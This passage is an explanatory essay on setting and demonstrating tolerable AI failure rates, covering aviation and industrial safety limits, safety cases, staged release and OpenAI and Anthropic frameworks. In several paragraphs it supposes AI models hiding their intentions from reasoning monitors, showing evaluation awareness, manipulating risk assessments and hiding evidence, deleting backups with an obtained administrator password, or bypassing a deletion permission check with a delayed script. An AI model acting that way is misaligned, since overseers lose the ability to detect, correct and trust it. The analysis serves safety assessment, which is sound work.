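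Aviation has worked on these problems for decades. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach, and all 92 people on board died. A crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. OpenAI's message-board sightings in late May were a similar near miss, since one team knew about them and the people who needed the information did not.

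Two years after the crash, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. OpenAI's framework encourages staff to raise concerns, but it provides for no comparable outside body to receive the reports and decide what to share with other companies.

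Even this system can't produce failure rates. People choose whether to report, so 800 reports of a mistake show only that it happened at least about 800 times. To measure rates, many airlines also analyse recorder data from routine flights, including those where the crew noticed nothing wrong. That gives them a count of events, such as unstable approaches, and the number of flights. Chatbot developers hold similar records in their conversation logs, but outsiders see the resulting rates only if a developer publishes them.

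## Deciding how rare and how certain is enough

Before releasing a system, someone has to choose the highest failure rate they will tolerate and decide how confident they must be that the true rate is lower. Both choices depend on severity, meaning how much harm one failure does. Even if they knew the exact failure rate, they would still have to choose the highest rate they will tolerate.

A developer might tolerate one rude reply in 10,000 and release a model with 90% confidence that the rate is no higher, since users will complain and the developer can retrain the model. For replies that help someone make a biological weapon, the tolerated failure rate has to be far lower and the required confidence far higher. People often confuse these two figures. "99% safe" could mean that 1% of uses fail, or that there is a 1% chance that the failure rate is above a limit, which must also be stated.

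### Limits in other industries

Aviation regulators start from severity. For large airliners, they sort failures of the aircraft's systems by their effects and set a limit for each class. The class also determines how many objectives the developers of any software involved must meet under the standard DO-178C, according to figures from Rushby and colleagues:

| Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Software objectives |
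|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| Hazardous: death or serious injury of a few people aboard | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 10⁻³ | 26 |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit from accident records. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one per 10 million hours for all such failures together. Regulators assumed an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target equally among them, so the limit applies to each way of failing. If an aircraft had 1,000 ways to fail, it could meet every individual limit and still exceed the overall target tenfold. A chatbot developer who copied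 this method would need to list the ways a chatbot can fail, and nobody knows how many there are.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. The limits below are for equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown system. The last column applies the 3/n rule to the upper end of each range.

| Level | Chance of failing on demand | Clean demands for 95% confidence |
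|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

Engineers work out the level from the accident they want to prevent. Suppose the pressure in a tank would rise dangerously once every ten years, and the operator can tolerate an explosion once every 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on at most one in 500 demands, which is level 2. Testers can check limits like these because the system acts rarely and only has to reduce an existing risk.

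British law requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so meeting a fixed limit isn't always enough. Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, this has meant that a company can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, generally treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, a company has to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth.

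Developers rarely publish the information needed to apply this rule to AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models that use tools after the Hugging Face attack, and that this adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. Suppose that 20% came to $200 million a year. If the monitoring prevented 30 failures a year that would each do $10 million of damage, the company would clearly have to pay for it. If it prevented five, the cost would be four times the benefit, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was grossly disproportionate. Making this comparison requires knowing the failure rate with and without the monitoring.

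Dong and colleagues propose using another existing principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which a learned system must be at least as safe overall as the people or conventional system it replaces. Comparisons of Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers follow the same logic. But a general chatbot has no single predecessor. A system with the same failure rate as its predecessor can also do more harm if people use it more. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice at the same rate per question as a telephone nurse but answers 1,000 times as many questions, it gives 1,000 times as many dangerous answers. Some of the people asking might otherwise have had worse advice, or none, so a fair comparison has to include them.

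### Approving software by how people built it

Regulators approve aircraft software if its developers met the DO-178C objectives for its level. These include checking that the requirements are consistent and that every part of the code traces back to a requirement. Regulators do not require a measured failure rate because they consider it infeasible to estimate how many errors remain in a finished program.

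The main argument for this practice is that a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take too long to measure, as Butler and Finelli showed. Airliners also have a very good safety record, and few serious accidents have involved software that failed to meet its requirements.

But the objectives have no established connection to the limits in the table. A catastrophic failure has to be 100 times as rare as a hazardous one, yet the software has to meet only two more objectives and have independent reviewers check a larger number of the total. Rushby and colleagues explain this by arguing that extra objectives increase confidence in a single claim, that the software has no serious faults. To test the idea, they suggest asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that all met seven particular objectives for low-level requirements, and to estimate how many might ever fail because of a flaw in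 those requirements. Without such estimates, nobody can tell whether meeting two more objectives reduces the risk a hundredfold.

A system can also meet every requirement and still be dangerous. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, but the developers had misjudged how dangerous the function could be and how pilots would respond to it.

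The practice is still reasonable for airliners, because decades of flying provide a check on it and most new aircraft keep much of an earlier design. That gives little support for approving a large language model in the same way, because the model has no written rules to trace and its predecessors have already failed unexpectedly.

### A limit for a billion messages a day

Suppose a chatbot answers a billion messages a day and its developer will tolerate an average of one severe failure a year. That is one in 365 billion messages:

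1 / (365 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹²

By the 3/n rule, showing this rate with 95% confidence takes about 1.1 trillion test messages with no failures, or three years of the same traffic. The rarest behaviour that OpenAI's replays could measure, one in 200,000 messages, is about 1.8 million times as common.

If failures are independent and average one a year, about 26% of years will have two or more. A developer who wants a 95% chance of getting through a year without a failure needs a failure rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, and demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 58 years of traffic. The limit also has to cover every kind of severe failure. If the developer divides the original limit equally among 100 kinds, each gets 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

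### Adding a second safeguard

Nobody can run such tests before a release, but a second safeguard may make them unnecessary. Suppose the chatbot produces a severe failure once in 10 million messages, and a filter checks every reply before the user sees it. To meet the limit of one a year, the filter can miss at most one such failure in 36,500:

10⁻⁷ × (1/36,500) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹²

Reaching 95% confidence in each figure takes 30 million clean messages for the chatbot and about 110,000 severe replies for the filter, which must catch them all. This is far more practical than testing 1.1 trillion messages.

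The multiplication works only if the filter is no more likely to miss the chatbot's real failures than the ones in its test. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's severe failures involve a coded way of writing that the filter can't read either. The filter misses all of these, so severe failures reach users at a rate of one in a billion, or one a day. Making the filter ten times as good at catching the other 99% leaves that rate almost unchanged. Even if only one in 36,500 severe failures involved a weakness shared by the chatbot and the filter, those failures would use up the whole yearly allowance.

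The developer could look for shared weaknesses by testing the filter on failures from ordinary use. But at one failure in 10 million messages, collecting 110,000 failures would take 1.1 trillion messages, as many as testing the whole system directly. Red-teamers can produce failures much faster, but the failures they produce may not include the kind that the filter misses.

A developer has better reason to expect safeguards to fail independently when they work in different ways. A backup that can restore deleted files, for example, doesn't depend on understanding the chatbot's output. A single event may still defeat both safeguards, such as an agent obtaining an administrator's password and deleting the backup along with the original files.

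OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection and concludes that the company should not rely only on sandboxing (running a model in a restricted environment). OpenAI depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training. As a model gains wider access, its alignment and the controls on the surrounding system become more important. But a model that learned to hide its intentions might both pass its alignment tests and get past a monitor that reads its reasoning, so OpenAI also measures monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

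Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, raises the possibility that AI systems might manipulate the results of a risk assessment if they do much of the research behind it. One misaligned model could then both cause a failure and hide the evidence of it. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers of such systems consider whether much of their key evidence is suspect.

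### Doubt about the argument itself

An argument for a low failure rate may contain a mistake, such as a false assumption of independence. If there is a 1% chance that a claimed failure probability of one in a million is wrong, the probability of failure could be as high as about one in 100 under Bishop and colleagues' worst-case formula. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) made a similar point in *Probing the Improbable* about arguments that particle colliders could not destroy the Earth. When the estimated risk is much smaller than the chance that the argument is flawed, the estimate is a poor guide to the real risk.

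The worst case is that the system always fails if the argument is wrong. Most mistakes would have milder effects:

| Failure rate if the argument is wrong | Overall chance of failure on the next use |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| Every use | 10,000 in a million |

The doubt adds more to the estimated failure rate than the claimed rate does only if a mistake would make the true rate at least about 100 times the claimed one. That is quite possible. If an assessor overlooked the 1% of uses that are in a language the tests left out, and the system usually fails in that language, the true rate would be nearly 10,000 times the claimed one.

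Experience with the system also limits the damage a mistake could do. After n clean uses, 1% doubt can add at most about 0.0037/n to the chance of failure on the next use. After only 3,700 clean uses, the doubt adds no more than one in a million. So for a claim of one in a million, the formula is far too pessimistic once the system has had even modest testing under realistic conditions.

The same calculation is less reassuring for the chatbot with a billion messages a day. If its developer were 99% sure that its rate of severe failures was at most 2.7 × 10⁻¹², then after one day without such a failure, the remaining 1% doubt could add at most 3.7 × 10⁻¹² to the average rate. This takes far less than three years of testing, but it depends on being 99% sure of a rate that nobody has measured. The average also doesn't show how the harm might be distributed. In the worst case, there is still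 about a 0.4% chance after that day that the chatbot has a severe failure roughly once a day.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer of a safety case states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. The argument is set out so that others can find the mistakes in it.

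For example, the main claim might be that a coding agent deletes a customer's files without permission at most once in 10 million tasks. Two smaller claims might be that every deletion passes through a permission check and that the check blocks any deletion the customer hasn't approved. Engineers could support these claims by inspecting the code and running tests.

A defeater is a specific reason a claim might be false. Here, the agent might write a script that deletes the files an hour later without going through the check. The engineers can extend the check to scripts, show that the agent cannot run one unattended, or record the gap as a remaining doubt. Keeping the defeater in the document lets a reviewer see whether anyone has answered it.

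Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed this approach further in Assurance 2.0, a framework they introduced in 2020. It requires authors to justify each step from evidence to claim, search actively for defeaters, and state any doubts that remain. They must also consider how likely they would have been to see the same evidence if the claim were false. By that standard, 3 million tests without a failure are strong evidence against a failure rate of one in a million, but a search that finds no failures is weak evidence if it would also have found none in most faulty models.

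A safety case is stronger if it has several independent lines of argument. If two lines each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1% if they are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. Bev Littlewood and David Wright (2007) analysed a mathematical example that combined testing with a formal check of the program. In one plausible version, adding the formal check cut the doubt to a third. They also found that a second line of entirely favourable evidence could sometimes reduce confidence. This can happen when both lines depend on the same specification, because implausibly good results may be a sign that the specification is wrong and that neither line could have detected a failure.

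Dong and colleagues apply safety cases to robots that contain learned classifiers. They start with a limit for the whole robot, ask what could go wrong with each of its functions, and trace how component failures could combine to cause an accident. Suppose a delivery robot may cause at most one collision in 10 million attempts to cross at a red light. If a car is coming in one case in 100, and a separate emergency brake fails once in 1,000, the classifier may mistake red for green once in 100:

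1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The tester can check the classifier's share with about 300 red lights. This again assumes that the classifier and the brake fail independently, but low sun could blind both the camera and the brake's sensor. Dong and colleagues also recommend continuing to estimate the main quantities after release, so that the argument can be revised if conditions change.

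For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, the main claim is harder to make precise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk, which leaves someone else to set the limit. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is a large argument of this kind. One of its main claims is that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Anthropic supports this with four lines of argument: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Each line alone supports only a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

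Whether these checks add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose a badly misaligned model had a 10% chance of getting through two of them and a 30% chance of getting through each of the others. If the checks were independent, it would get through all four about once in 1,100 tries. If they shared the same blind spots, it could get through all four as often as once in ten. Anthropic lists several reasons for doubt, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. That could affect both the tests of the current models and the experience with earlier ones. The assessment also includes a review by Claude, which is useful for finding errors but isn't independent of the models under review.

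### The risk of arguing for the desired answer

People who write safety cases usually work for the organisation that wants to release the system. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the objection that asking people to argue that a system is safe encourages motivated reasoning instead of objective assessment.

This has happened with conventional systems. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A public inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, which better work could have revealed. Those responsible had generally assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

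The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer replies, in the same discussion, that most of the value of safety cases will come from making researchers think more clearly. He says working on them made him consider problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. This is a good reason to write one, but it doesn't show that others should trust the conclusion, because a researcher can understand a problem better and still be too generous in judging whether the company has solved it.

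A more direct answer is to make someone else responsible for attacking the argument. Under guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026, a second team member looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent, to which those responsible for the training run must respond. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and that each can veto the run. A dissenter from the same team may still share its assumptions and its interest in finishing on time. OpenAI could measure how well this process works by planting errors in a safety case and counting how many the reviewers find.

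Anthropic is working towards regular outside review and commits to using reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report covers models able to automate AI research and its public version omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests a review. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic doesn't yet promise to wait for their comments before its board considers the report. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. When a reviewer accepts a report's conclusion but not its argument, the agreement depends on the reviewer's own reasons.

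Outside review doesn't solve the problem of failures nobody has thought of. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi worries that OpenAI's guidelines rely on listing risks and addressing each one. A developer could address every risk on the list and still miss the one that matters. He considers the guidelines a large improvement on current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

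### Releasing in stages

A developer can also gather evidence by releasing a system to a few people, then to more if nothing goes wrong. The size of each stage should depend on what the earlier ones support. After n clean uses, the 95% bound is 3/n, so the next N uses should produce at most 3N/n failures on average. If the developer can tolerate H failures in the next stage, it can be no larger than:

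N = H · n / 3

After 3 million clean uses, the limits are:

| Failures tolerable in the next stage | Largest next stage |
|---|---|
| 30 | 30 million uses |
| 3 | 3 million uses |
| 0.001 | 1,000 uses |

If the developer can tolerate three failures per stage, each clean stage doubles the total record, and the tenth can include 1.5 billion messages. But if the failure would be a disaster and the developer can accept only a one-in-1,000 chance of it, the next stage can add only 0.03% to the record, and doubling the record would take about 2,080 such stages. Staged release can therefore show fairly quickly that repairable failures are rare, but a developer worried about a disaster needs strong evidence before the first stage. Rushby and colleagues' account of how confidence in a new aircraft grows with its fleet also depends on strong early evidence, because regulators start out fairly sure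 that the software has no serious faults.

A release should count as reversible only if the company can undo the harm as well as withdraw the system. A company can withdraw a chatbot within hours, but it can't make a secret private again after the chatbot has published it. If the company publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model either, because other people already have copies.

The developer also has to notice failures before the next stage starts. If use doubles every day and a failure takes a week to detect, use will have grown 128-fold by then. Early users may also differ from later ones. A company's own staff are unlikely to attack its model as persistently as strangers will, so an internal trial that finds no failures is weak evidence about deliberate misuse.

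OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before its public release. It trains its most capable models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the training environment. Help Net Security reports that in August 2026 OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Smaller runs reduce the possible damage, but they may not reveal a problem that appears only at full size. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its own argument.

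Researchers and company staff disagree about how far staged release should extend. After its long-running agent failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, OpenAI concluded that this reinforced the value of releasing models gradually and learning from use. David Robinson, a former employee who helped draft the company's safety framework, argues that this approach is no longer enough for increasingly powerful systems. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airports, with careful planning and several layers of safeguards, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. His criticism is strongest for failures that no one could undo. A small trial with good monitoring is probably still the best way to find out whether a model sometimes flatters its users.

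### What developers have committed to

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

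Under OpenAI's rules, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. The company also wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block a run. Neither The Indian Express nor 卜 reports a value for those thresholds, a tolerable failure rate or a required level of confidence.

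Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, states its recommendations and commitments in words, without a tolerable failure rate or confidence level. For example, it recommends that developers of widely trusted AI systems make "a strong argument" that the systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely. The policy does include numbers for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Its threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation.

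Anthropic used to commit to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since version 3 of its policy, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it still commits to delaying development until it has a strong argument for safety. Otherwise, it may consider how much risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models. If that comparison plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the oversight trust must both approve.

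Comparing a model with its competitors is like requiring it to be at least as safe as an existing system, but the competitors may not be acceptably safe themselves. Suppose five companies each add an independent 1% chance of catastrophe a year. Each could truthfully call its own share small compared with the rest, yet the total is about 4.9% a year. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to say so when its models pose a significant absolute risk. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the greater transparency but notes that it still relies largely on the company's own reporting. GovAI prefers honesty about the constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

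California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no threshold for how unlikely such an incident must be. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and deals with the legal definition separately.

A company would struggle to defend a precise rate for a catastrophe that has never happened. But for failures it can count, it could publish a limit on their rate before each release and then report whether the model stayed within it. OpenAI already forecasts the rates of harassment and other violations in real use, so for those failures it mainly has to choose the limit.

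Both companies have since proposed rules for all developers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The company accepts that interpreting the standards will involve some judgement. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws that would let regulators block the release or internal use of models with unacceptable risks (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). By then, Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to meet a higher safety standard. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.
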